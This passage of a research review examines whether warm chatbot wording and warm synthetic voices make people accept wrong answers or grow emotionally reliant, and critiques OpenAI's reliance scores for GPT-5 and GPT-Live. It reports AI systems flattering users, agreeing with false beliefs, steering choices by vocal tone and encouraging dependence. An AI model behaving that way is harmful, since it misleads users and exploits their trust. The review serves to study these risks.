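| Outcome | Coefficient for the warm chatbot | Odds ratio | p-value |
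|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the chatbot when it was wrong | 0.72 | 2.1 | 0.030 |
| Agreed with the chatbot when it was right | 0.66 | 1.9 | 0.057 |
| Answered correctly when the chatbot was wrong | −0.29 | 0.7 | 0.347 |
| Opened any non-AI web page | −0.59 | 0.6 | 0.502 |

The odds ratio is $e$ raised to the power of the coefficient. A value of 2.1 means the warm chatbot roughly doubled the odds of agreement. Someone who would have accepted half of the neutral chatbot's wrong answers would accept about 67% of the warm chatbot's.

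The simplest reading of Yazan and colleagues' results is that friendly wording made people more likely to accept the chatbot's answers, right or wrong. They emphasise that the effect was significant only for wrong answers, but the coefficients for wrong and right answers are nearly the same, and the p-values fall just on either side of the usual 0.05 threshold.

The extra agreement did not clearly reduce the number of questions people answered correctly. Each question had four options, so some people who accepted the warm chatbot's wrong answer might otherwise have chosen a different wrong one. The increase in agreement was also the only statistically significant effect of warmth in the paper's main analyses, so it is worth replicating before anyone relies on it.

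The researchers found no sign that people checked the warm chatbot less, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out either a large fall or a large rise in checking. Checking seemed to be mostly habit, since 82 people opened ordinary web pages for all six questions and 63 did so for none. Participants may also have been unusual, because most of those invited dropped out after learning they had to install the extension.

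The same team got a different result with a different task. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) told 407 people about a fictional city planning a flood barrier. Experts recommended setting money aside for the project's risks, and participants decided whether to approve it. They then talked to a text assistant that argued that the experts had exaggerated. The assistant had the same arguments in every condition but added greetings, praise and emojis in some.

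Adding warm features such as emojis and praise made a plain assistant less persuasive. Participants' confidence in the experts fell by about seven points less, on a 0-to-100 scale, than with the neutral version. The researchers suggest that emojis may have made the assistant look incompetent in a serious discussion, or that praise may have revealed its intent to persuade. Warmth did not make the assistant less persuasive when it also explained its points in terms of the participant's job or hobbies.

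Decisions barely differed between versions of the assistant. With each version, between 54% and 60% of those who had first approved the budget rejected it after the conversation. The task had no right answer, a weakness it shares with OpenAI's persuasion study of GPT-4o's voice. Still, the two experiments together suggest that friendly wording does not reliably make advice more influential, and that a style suited to trivia questions may backfire in a budget debate.

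### Mandarin voices that steered choices

The largest effects of voice come from a small experiment in China. *The Manipulative Power of Voice Characteristics* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a company could use tone to steer people. Thirty-six young adults listened to synthetic female voices in Mandarin while shopping and while looking for information. In one information task, participants chose between statements, and the researchers varied the voice that read a false one.

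| Voice reading the false statement | Chose it when the voice was neutral | Chose it when the voice was altered |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly | 34.8% | 55.9% |
| Authoritative | 22.7% | 77.3% |
| Emotional | 27.2% | 81.8% |

Unlike the self-diagnosis experiment, this one had a wrong answer, and people chose it more often when they heard a friendly voice. This is the most direct evidence that vocal warmth can produce over-trust. However, the friendly voice was significantly less effective than the authoritative and emotional ones.

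The exact figures deserve little weight. The percentages match very small counts, such as 5 and then 17 people out of 22. The neutral results alone range from 22.7% to 34.8%, which suggests that the statements or chance also affected the choices. If the competing statements stayed in a neutral voice, people may have picked the altered one partly because it stood out. The friendly voice also differed from the neutral one in more than warmth. The researchers intended it to be higher pitched, but its standard version was lower, averaging 225 hertz against 248 for the neutral voice.

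In shopping, an exaggerated authoritative voice raised the share who chose the promoted product from 2.9% to 61.7%. Zhang and colleagues report this as an increase of 2,027.6%, which is so large mainly because the starting share was tiny. Friendly and emotional voices worked best in moderation. One participant said an exaggerated friendly voice "just feels fake". If this pattern holds more widely, training that keeps rewarding a warmer voice could eventually make it less persuasive.

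Many other experiments on persuasive voices compare speech with text, so they cannot isolate warmth. In *Examining the persuasiveness of text and voice agents*, Voorveld, Panteli and colleagues (2024) had 212 people talk to an assistant that recommended a camera. People thought better of the brand when the assistant spoke with intonation fitted to what they already knew than when it gave its advice as text. The cause may be the intonation or just hearing a voice. *Is voice really persuasive?* reports an experiment with 450 people in which a text assistant unexpectedly came across as more human-like than a voice assistant.

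### The gap between stated trust and behaviour

*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from relying on advice, which is a choice. These experiments suggest that the two often do not change together, so developers may not be able to measure over-trust with a questionnaire.

| Experiment | What was warmer | Stated trust | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Röthlingshöfer and colleagues, self-diagnosis | Voice | Higher | No detectable change in diagnoses |
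| Yazan and colleagues, flood budget | Wording | No detectable change | No detectable change in decisions |
| Zhang and colleagues, information tasks | Voice | Lower | More people chose the false statement |

In the Mandarin experiment, the friendly voice lowered trust ratings from 4.91 to 4.42 on a seven-point scale, even though it led more people to choose the false statement. One participant found it pleasant but said it "didn't inspire confidence in the seriousness of the answers". The choices came from a task with political statements and these ratings from a separate task with claims about climate, so the results don't prove that people followed a voice they distrusted. They do show that a survey of trust could have missed the effect on choices.

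Part of the explanation may be that trust has more than one component. In the flood experiment, Yazan and colleagues asked separately about trust in the assistant's competence and emotional trust, such as feeling comfortable relying on it. Only trust in its competence predicted whether people followed its advice. This fits the other results reasonably well. The expressive voice in the self-diagnosis experiment sounded warmer but no more competent, and did not change decisions, while the authoritative Mandarin voice changed them a great deal. A warm voice may therefore mislead people mainly when it also makes the assistant sound competent. No experiment has yet tested this by varying warmth and apparent competence separately in the same voice.

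People can also keep following an adviser they have learned to distrust. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had students discuss science and logic questions with a text assistant that argued for a predetermined answer. Some students had an assistant that was wrong four times in a row, and they learned the correct answer after each conversation. At the end, these students rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7 and said that it was often wrong, yet 61% had adopted its answer to the fifth and last question.

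That figure should be compared with a baseline, because the researchers chose a final question that each student felt unsure about. They estimated that about 40% of all students would have switched by chance. The assistant was also right about half the time on that question. Even so, the students were easier to persuade than their ratings suggested.

In a second experiment, Jones and colleagues did not reveal the correct answers. An assistant with a record of being wrong persuaded people 48% of the time, no less often than one with a perfect record. Most users of voice assistants are in a similar position, since they usually ask about things they do not know and may never learn whether the answer was right. Flattery was the persuasion strategy most closely associated with success. The researchers did not assign it at random, but the association is a reason to test warm wording separately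 from a warm voice.

Stated trust has some use as a measure. In the information-search experiment, people who said they trusted chatbots in general agreed with more of the wrong answers and opened fewer web pages to check them. The same trust helped them when the chatbot was right. However, Yazan and colleagues asked about trust only after the task, so agreeing with the chatbot could have influenced how much trust people reported.

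### Why a survey cannot establish the cause

Surveys, unlike short experiments, reach people who use voice assistants at home. In October 2026, KU News' *Humanlike design of AI voice assistants helps users disregard security risks* described a survey of 277 users by Andrew Chen of the University of Kansas and colleagues. People who found their assistant more human-like enjoyed it more, and those who enjoyed it more saw less security risk in it and were less inclined to stop using it. After accounting for enjoyment, the analysis found no direct link between human-likeness and perceived risk.

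The headline presents this as cause and effect. The team used structural equation modelling, in which researchers draw a diagram of arrows between the things they measured and estimate the strength of each arrow from the correlations. The data help show how well a diagram fits, but several diagrams can fit equally well.

Suppose that $X$ is how human the assistant seems, $M$ is enjoyment and $Y$ is perceived risk. If human-likeness affects risk only by way of enjoyment, and the relationships are straight lines, the three correlations must satisfy

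$$r_{XY} = r_{XM} \times r_{MY}$$

If human-likeness affects perceived risk only through enjoyment, then invented correlations of 0.5 between human-likeness and enjoyment and −0.4 between enjoyment and perceived risk should give a correlation of −0.2 between human-likeness and perceived risk, the product of the two. The same correlation would result if the causes ran in the opposite direction. People who worry less about security may enjoy the assistant more, and people who enjoy it may come to think of it as more human. It would also result if enjoyment affected both how human the assistant seems and how risky it seems.

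Something the survey did not measure could also explain its results. Years of using Alexa without any trouble may lead someone to enjoy it, think of it almost as a person and worry little about security. In that case, changing the voice would not affect their sense of risk. The survey also covered only users, so it left out anyone too worried to start using an assistant.

Chen's conclusion may still be right. He argues that people use their feelings about an assistant as a shortcut because they find it hard to judge the technology behind it. According to KU News, the team also found that the link grew steeper as people felt more comfortable, which developers of very warm voices should take seriously. To test the idea, researchers would have to assign voices at random and measure enjoyment, perceived risk and belief in wrong answers. Belief in wrong answers needs its own measure because a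 user can stop worrying about who hears the recordings and still double-check the facts.

In *How Social Cues in Virtual Assistants Influence Concerns and Persuasion*, Voorveld and Araujo gave 180 people a recommendation through a smart speaker, through a phone's voice assistant or as text on a phone. Those who heard the smart speaker were the most concerned about security, and participants found text the most persuasive. These findings differ from the Kansas result but do not refute it, because the experiment compared speech with text, not a warm voice with a flat one. They do suggest that a more human form of communication does not always put people at ease.

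### How errors and acceptance multiply

Training text models for warmth can make them wrong more often, and these experiments suggest that warmth can sometimes make people more likely to accept an error. If both happen in the same assistant, the effects multiply. Let $e$ be the share of answers that are wrong and $a$ the share of wrong answers that users accept. The share of all answers that mislead someone is

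$$m = e \times a$$

The numbers in this table are invented.

| | Wrong answers | Wrong answers that users accept | Answers that mislead a user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original assistant | 10% | 50% | 5% |
| More errors only | 15% | 50% | 7.5% |
| More acceptance only | 10% | 60% | 6% |
| Both | 15% | 60% | 9% |

Errors rise by half and acceptance by a fifth, so misleading answers rise by 80% (1.5 × 1.2 = 1.8). The combined increase of four percentage points is slightly larger than the sum of the two separate increases, because users also accept more of the additional errors. Testing only the model's accuracy or only the listeners' acceptance would therefore miss part of the harm.

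Using a warmer speech synthesiser with the same text model can affect only how often people accept the advice, while training that changes the words can also affect how often the advice is wrong. *Probing Warmth-Mediated Harm in Speech-Enabled LLMs for Mental-Health Conversations* (2026) reports that earlier research had not evaluated the trade-off between warmth and reliability in audio models.

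The experiments run so far have been too small to measure acceptance of wrong advice reliably. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in acceptance from 50% to 60%, researchers would need about 390 independent responses to wrong answers for each voice. The self-diagnosis experiment had 162 contradicting trials per voice, and these were not all independent because each participant contributed several.

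The multiplication is also valid only if users are equally likely to accept every kind of error, and they probably are not. Warm text models are most prone to agreeing with a user's false beliefs, an error that users are probably especially likely to accept. In the self-diagnosis experiment, people kept their diagnosis in 98.8% of trials when the AI confirmed it, and their confidence rose by almost a full point. When the AI contradicted them, they switched to its suggestion in 45.7% of trials.

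If those rates carried over to people who start out mistaken, an accurate assistant would correct about 46 in every 100, while one that agreed with them would correct about one and make the rest more confident. Most of the harm would then come from what the assistant said, and an assistant with a flat voice could cause it as easily as one with a warm voice.

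## How OpenAI tested its 2026 voice models for emotional reliance

When OpenAI withdrew its flattering update in April 2025, it did not yet test new models for emotional reliance before release. It introduced a test for text models that October, and in July 2026 it published reliance scores for GPT-Live, the voice models that replaced Advanced Voice Mode as ChatGPT's default. The scores rate the assistant's replies and don't measure what happens to users.

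### What counts as a failure

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) introduced the test with an update to GPT-5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model. The model under test writes a reply, and another language model grades it. The reply fails if it contains anything that OpenAI's policies on "unhealthy emotional dependence or attachment to ChatGPT" forbid. If $f$ of $n$ replies fail, the score is

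$$\text{score} = 1 - \frac{f}{n}$$

OpenAI calls this measure "not_unsafe", which is accurate, because a reply only has to avoid forbidden content. A curt or useless reply can pass.

According to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Flags Emotional Reliance On ChatGPT As A Safety Risk*, clinicians helped define unhealthy attachment, and OpenAI trained the model to discourage exclusive attachment to ChatGPT. By that standard, an assistant would presumably fail if it told a lonely user they needed nobody else, but pass if it said it had enjoyed the chat and asked after the user's sister. OpenAI published neither the test conversations nor the grading instructions with its scores, so outsiders cannot see how it distinguishes friendliness from encouraging dependence. When the next set of results appeared, the software developer Simon Willison complained of "vanishingly little detail" about what the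 tests covered beyond category names (Willison, 2025).

On OpenAI's test for emotional reliance, the August 2025 version of GPT-5 Instant scored 0.507 and the updated version of 3 October scored 0.976. Failures fell from about 49 in 100 replies to about two. OpenAI warns that these error rates do not represent ordinary conversations, because it built the test around cases that its existing models handled badly.

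Choosing cases this way also favours the newer model. Two equally good models can fail on different cases, so a test built from one model's failures will make the other look better. Some of the improvement was probably still real. OpenAI worked with more than 170 mental health experts on the update and reports that the update reduced replies that fell short of the desired behaviour by 65 to 80% across several kinds of distress.

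After the update, the model's accuracy on SimpleQA, a set of about 4,000 factual questions, fell slightly from 0.46 to 0.44, and its rate of made-up answers rose slightly from 0.49 to 0.52. A developer can reduce emotional reliance, one of the two risks of a warm assistant, without changing the conditions for over-trust.

### When the test and real use disagree

In November 2025, OpenAI made the test part of its standard safety review before a release, according to its *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025). The Instant models usually answer at once, while the Thinking models reason longer first.

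| Model | Emotional-reliance score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 Instant, August 2025 | 0.688 |
| GPT-5 Instant, October 2025 | 0.986 |
| GPT-5.1 Instant | 0.945 |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 0.785 |

GPT-5.1 Instant, which OpenAI describes as more conversational than its earlier chat model, had a failure rate of 5.5% on this test, about four times the earlier model's 1.4%. The difference is consistent with a more conversational manner inviting attachment, but the models also differed in other ways, including when they paused to reason, so the comparison can't show whether manner caused the difference.

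The August model scored 0.507 in the October document and 0.688 in the November one. OpenAI had warned that the new tests might change, and evidently the cases or the grading had changed. Scores from different documents are therefore not comparable, even when they have the same label.

OpenAI also measured how often the models gave undesired replies in live use, by giving some users the new version while others kept the old one. Such replies are extremely rare, which makes the live results imprecise. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the old version gives an undesired reply in one conversation in 10,000, the new version does so twice as often, and OpenAI tries each on 100,000 conversations. It would expect about 10 undesired replies from the old version and 20 from the new one. The margin of error on the difference is about ±11, so OpenAI couldn't reliably distinguish even a doubling from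 chance.

GPT-5.1 Instant appeared to behave slightly worse than the October model in both the test and live use, though confidence in the live result was low. GPT-5.1 Thinking scored slightly lower than its predecessor in the test but improved on it in live use, and OpenAI had high confidence in that improvement.

The design of the test may explain the conflict. Its conversations are typically very long, and OpenAI seeds them with undesired replies from earlier models. The model being tested therefore has to break an existing pattern of encouraging emotional reliance. That is a useful skill to test, but in most real conversations what matters is whether the model starts the pattern.

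### Speech without turns

Advanced Voice Mode waited for silence before replying, so it could start talking when the user had only paused to think. GPT-Live is full-duplex, which means it listens and speaks at the same time. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026), it decides many times a second whether to speak, keep listening, pause, interrupt or call on another tool. It can also say "mhmm" or "yeah" while the user is still talking. 钛媒体's *OpenAI的新语音模型，先把用户烦到了*, a Chinese article from the day after the launch, notes that the French laboratory Kyutai and the chip maker Nvidia had built full-duplex models earlier.

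This is likely to make an assistant seem more human. Nass and colleagues thought attention to the user was one of the cues that would prompt people to treat a machine socially, and a well-timed "mhmm" is one of the clearest signs of attention in conversation. A turn-based assistant is silent while the user speaks, but a full-duplex one can make these sounds throughout a long confession. A classifier that looks for affectionate words would not detect them. Full-duplex speech also removes some of the awkward gaps that used to remind people they were talking to a machine.

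The murmurs could also affect trust. "Yeah" can mean "I'm listening" or "you're right", and people usually tell the two apart by tone and timing. If someone explains a mistaken belief about a medicine and hears "yeah" halfway through, they may take it as agreement before the assistant has considered the claim, and the assistant may not correct them afterward.

Neither effect has been shown for GPT-Live. A simpler possibility is that an assistant that stops interrupting people is just less irritating, and that they will use it for recipes and directions without becoming more attached to it. Researchers could test this by giving people the same full-duplex model with the murmurs switched on or off and comparing how attached they were after some weeks.

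OpenAI did measure preference, by having people compare GPT-Live with Advanced Voice Mode in matched conversations of five to ten minutes. They strongly preferred the new models, both overall and for conversational flow and naturalness. The company says it designed these comparisons to measure pleasantness as well as flow. Five to ten minutes is about the length of one session in the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, where people's initial preference for a relationship-seeking AI was stronger than their lasting one. OpenAI presents the comparisons as evaluations and does not disclose whether it also used similar ratings as a reward in training.

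Early users were sharply divided over the new manner, according to a 钛媒体 article whose title translates roughly as "OpenAI's new voice model starts by annoying its users". Some saw great potential, particularly for programming by voice, but many found the frequent acknowledgements tiresome. The article relies on a selection of online comments from the first hours, which can't show how common the irritation was or whether it lasted. Still, they suggest that more human-like behaviour doesn't always appeal. Some listeners may feel hurried by the same acknowledgements that make others feel heard, and people who turn the voice off are unlikely to become reliant on it.

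### The scores for GPT-Live

OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) gives results for two models, GPT-Live-1 for paying users and GPT-Live-1 mini for free users, and compares each with the version of Advanced Voice Mode that it replaced. OpenAI ran one test on recordings from people who had agreed to share their voice conversations, and another on prompts that it generated from its safety policies and converted to speech. Higher scores are better.

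| Emotional-reliance test | Advanced Voice Mode | GPT-Live-1 | Advanced Voice Mode mini | GPT-Live-1 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts from real users | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Synthetic prompts | 0.72 | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.89 |

Both new models failed far less often than the old ones on synthetic prompts. On prompts from real users, the mini model did no better than its predecessor, and GPT-Live-1 failed 18% of the time, up from 12% for the model before it. OpenAI calls the increase a slight regression that was not statistically significant.

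How much comfort that gives depends on the number of prompts, $n$, which OpenAI did not publish. If the two scores came from independent samples, the standard error of the difference would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.88 \times 0.12}{n} + \frac{0.82 \times 0.18}{n}}$$

With 100 prompts, the standard error is 0.05 and the margin of error is about ten percentage points either way, so the result would be consistent with anything from a fall of 16 points to a rise of four. A fall of six points becomes significant at about 270 prompts, so the test was probably smaller than that. If both models answered the same prompts, as seems likely, a paired comparison could be somewhat more precise. Even so, the result doesn't rule out a decline large enough to matter a good deal.

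OpenAI again built the tests around cases that the existing voice models had not handled ideally, which should favour the new models. GPT-Live-1 still scored lower, so the fall is harder to dismiss.

Most other categories improved on real prompts as well as synthetic ones:

| Category | Real prompts, old and new | Synthetic prompts, old and new |
|---|---|---|
| Illicit behaviour | 0.74 → 0.97 | 0.63 → 0.97 |
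| Self-harm | 0.89 → 0.96 | 0.72 → 0.98 |
| Mental health | 0.90 → 0.90 | 0.57 → 0.84 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.88 → 0.82 | 0.72 → 0.91 |

These figures are for the full-size models. In the two categories closest to the user's emotional life, the models improved greatly on synthetic prompts but not on real ones. OpenAI explains in general terms that synthetic prompts are built to present clear risks, while real conversations are more ambiguous, have longer histories and include users who keep pushing the model toward unsafe replies. It adds that failures on real prompts can be subtler and less severe.

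That explanation fits emotional reliance particularly well. A written test case has to include the problem it tests for, so the user might say that ChatGPT is the only one who understands them, and a trained model can recognise such a line. A real user may never say it so plainly. They might come back each evening, mention that they skipped a dinner with friends, and ask the assistant to stay on the line a bit longer, without any single sentence breaking a rule or inviting the model to break one. Requests for illegal help are easier to spot, both in tests and in real conversations.

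Transluce, an independent group that studies AI behaviour, found a similar gap in how AI models respond to users in mental health crises. In August 2026 it reported on more than 50,000 simulated conversations. Newer models responded much better when the crisis was obvious, but still sometimes struggled with less clear-cut material such as creative writing and role play about suicide. The tests covered suicidal thinking, psychosis and mania rather than reliance, so they support the general pattern but do not confirm OpenAI's result.

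### Words or sound

Neither of these tests clearly measured how the assistant sounded, although OpenAI calls both "voice-native". For the prompts from real users, OpenAI lists three steps in order: transcribing the audio, generating the model's reply and evaluating that reply. If that order is literal, the model's input was a transcript rather than the user's audio.

With synthetic prompts, the model received audio, but the speech was synthesised from text written from safety policies, so any feeling in it came from the synthesiser. On this reading, neither test gave the model a real person's voice, so neither covered the case that matters most for vocal warmth, in which an assistant hears someone close to tears and chooses a tone for its answer.

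OpenAI does not say whether people or language models graded GPT-Live's replies, or whether the grader listened to them. It used language models to grade its reliance tests for text, and most of its 2024 tests of GPT-4o's voice scored transcripts, so the grader most likely read transcripts here too. If so, GPT-Live's tone of voice could not affect its scores either.

The sample also has a bias that OpenAI could hardly avoid, because it includes only recordings that people chose to share. OpenAI removed personal details before testing, but someone who confides in ChatGPT every night may still be less willing to share those recordings than someone who asks it about football. The test could therefore underrepresent the most reliant users, the people it was meant to protect.

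The scores also don't measure users' reliance over time, since each shows only whether a reply broke a policy. At launch, OpenAI announced longer-term measurement and monitoring of emotional reliance, which would build on its earlier research with the MIT Media Lab, but it gave no method, timetable or results. The company could do this on a large scale, since more than 150 million people talk to ChatGPT each week through Voice, Dictation and similar features, though Dictation only turns speech into text and doesn't speak back.

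The system card doesn't address over-trust. OpenAI reports elsewhere that GPT-Live-1 did much better than Advanced Voice Mode on expert-level science questions, where it can pass work to a stronger model in the background. Fewer errors should mean that fewer people are misled, unless people also check the answers less.

### Red teaming and live safeguards

Red teamers from inside and outside OpenAI tested GPT-Live in several languages, with the surrounding safety systems switched off so they could see what the model itself would do. They began before the model had received any safety training, then completed two more rounds as OpenAI added safeguards. Besides emotional reliance and self-harm, they tested scams and manipulation, voices that sounded like children's, impersonation, attempts to get the model to identify a speaker, and distorted audio.

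According to OpenAI, early findings led it to concentrate on sexual content, emotional reliance and self-harm, whereas the model already complied with policy on voice cloning and impersonation. Voice imitation, which had drawn attention in 2024 when GPT-4o sometimes slipped into the user's voice, therefore needed little further work. But a fluent conversational model without safety training evidently encouraged emotional reliance often enough to make it a priority. OpenAI concludes that later rounds showed its remedies to be "robust". However, it published no examples, counts or failure rates from the red teaming, and the test on real users' prompts gives reason to doubt that the remedies for emotional reliance were robust.

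Other safeguards operate during the conversation. The system checks what the user says and what the model generates. If it detects a possible danger, it can steer or interrupt the reply, play a spoken safety message or show support resources on the screen. In higher-risk cases, it can end the call. This approach suits emergencies such as a threat of self-harm, which occurs at a particular moment when a monitor can act. It is less suited to reliance, which builds up over weeks of individually harmless conversations. Hanging up on a dependent user could also cause the distress that the safeguard is meant to prevent.

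To prevent impersonation, ChatGPT offers only nine preset voices, which OpenAI remastered for GPT-Live. Other safeguards stop the model from imitating real people, though OpenAI does not describe them in detail. At the end of July 2026, OpenAI also began adding SynthID, a watermark that software can detect, to supported audio from GPT-Live. The watermark can help expose fraudulent recordings, but it does not help users who become attached to a voice they know is artificial.

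Other companies' products don't have to use those nine voices. OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API*, which announced the model's release to outside developers in September 2026, lists custom voices among the model's features. A company that sells companionship could therefore use the same model as a company that sells train tickets, but give it a much more tender voice. Scores for ChatGPT's voices would be weak evidence of how users respond to either company's product.

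### The October update and the lack of a common test

OpenAI has already replaced the model it tested in July with GPT-Live-1.1. According to 凤凰网科技's *GPT-Live-1.1语音模型向开发者开放* (2026), a Chinese news report, the new model has powered voice conversations for ChatGPT's Plus and Pro subscribers since 15 October, and OpenAI opened it to developers on 20 November. OpenAI says it recognizes letters and numbers more accurately and follows instructions better. OpenAI's *Deployment safety*, an index of its safety documents, lists a separate system card for GPT-Live-1.1. The July score of 0.82 therefore applies only to GPT-Live-1.

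A voice model that follows instructions better could reduce or increase the risk of reliance. If a bank told its assistant to stay businesslike, the assistant would do so for longer. It might also keep calling a lonely user "darling" for longer if the user asked it to, unless its safety training overrode the request. Kirk and colleagues' simulated users changed personalities that had been set by prompts in this way, so an assistant could realistically become more affectionate than its developer intended.

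None of OpenAI's scores show how its voices rank against those of Google, Anthropic, Amazon or a specialist voice company. The prompts are private, and OpenAI's own policies define what counts as a failure. The hard cases come from the weak points of its earlier models, so a rival's assistant could fail on different conversations.

Transluce has shown that different companies' models can be compared, at least for mental health crises. It tested 77 variants of models released between May 2024 and July 2026 by developers including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic supplied anonymised information about how real users seek support, which made the simulated users more realistic. Those two companies and Google DeepMind also gave Transluce special access to study how their consumer apps differ from the versions that outside testers normally use. Voice products could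 be compared for emotional reliance in much the same way, provided that graders listened to the replies and someone followed up with users a few months later.
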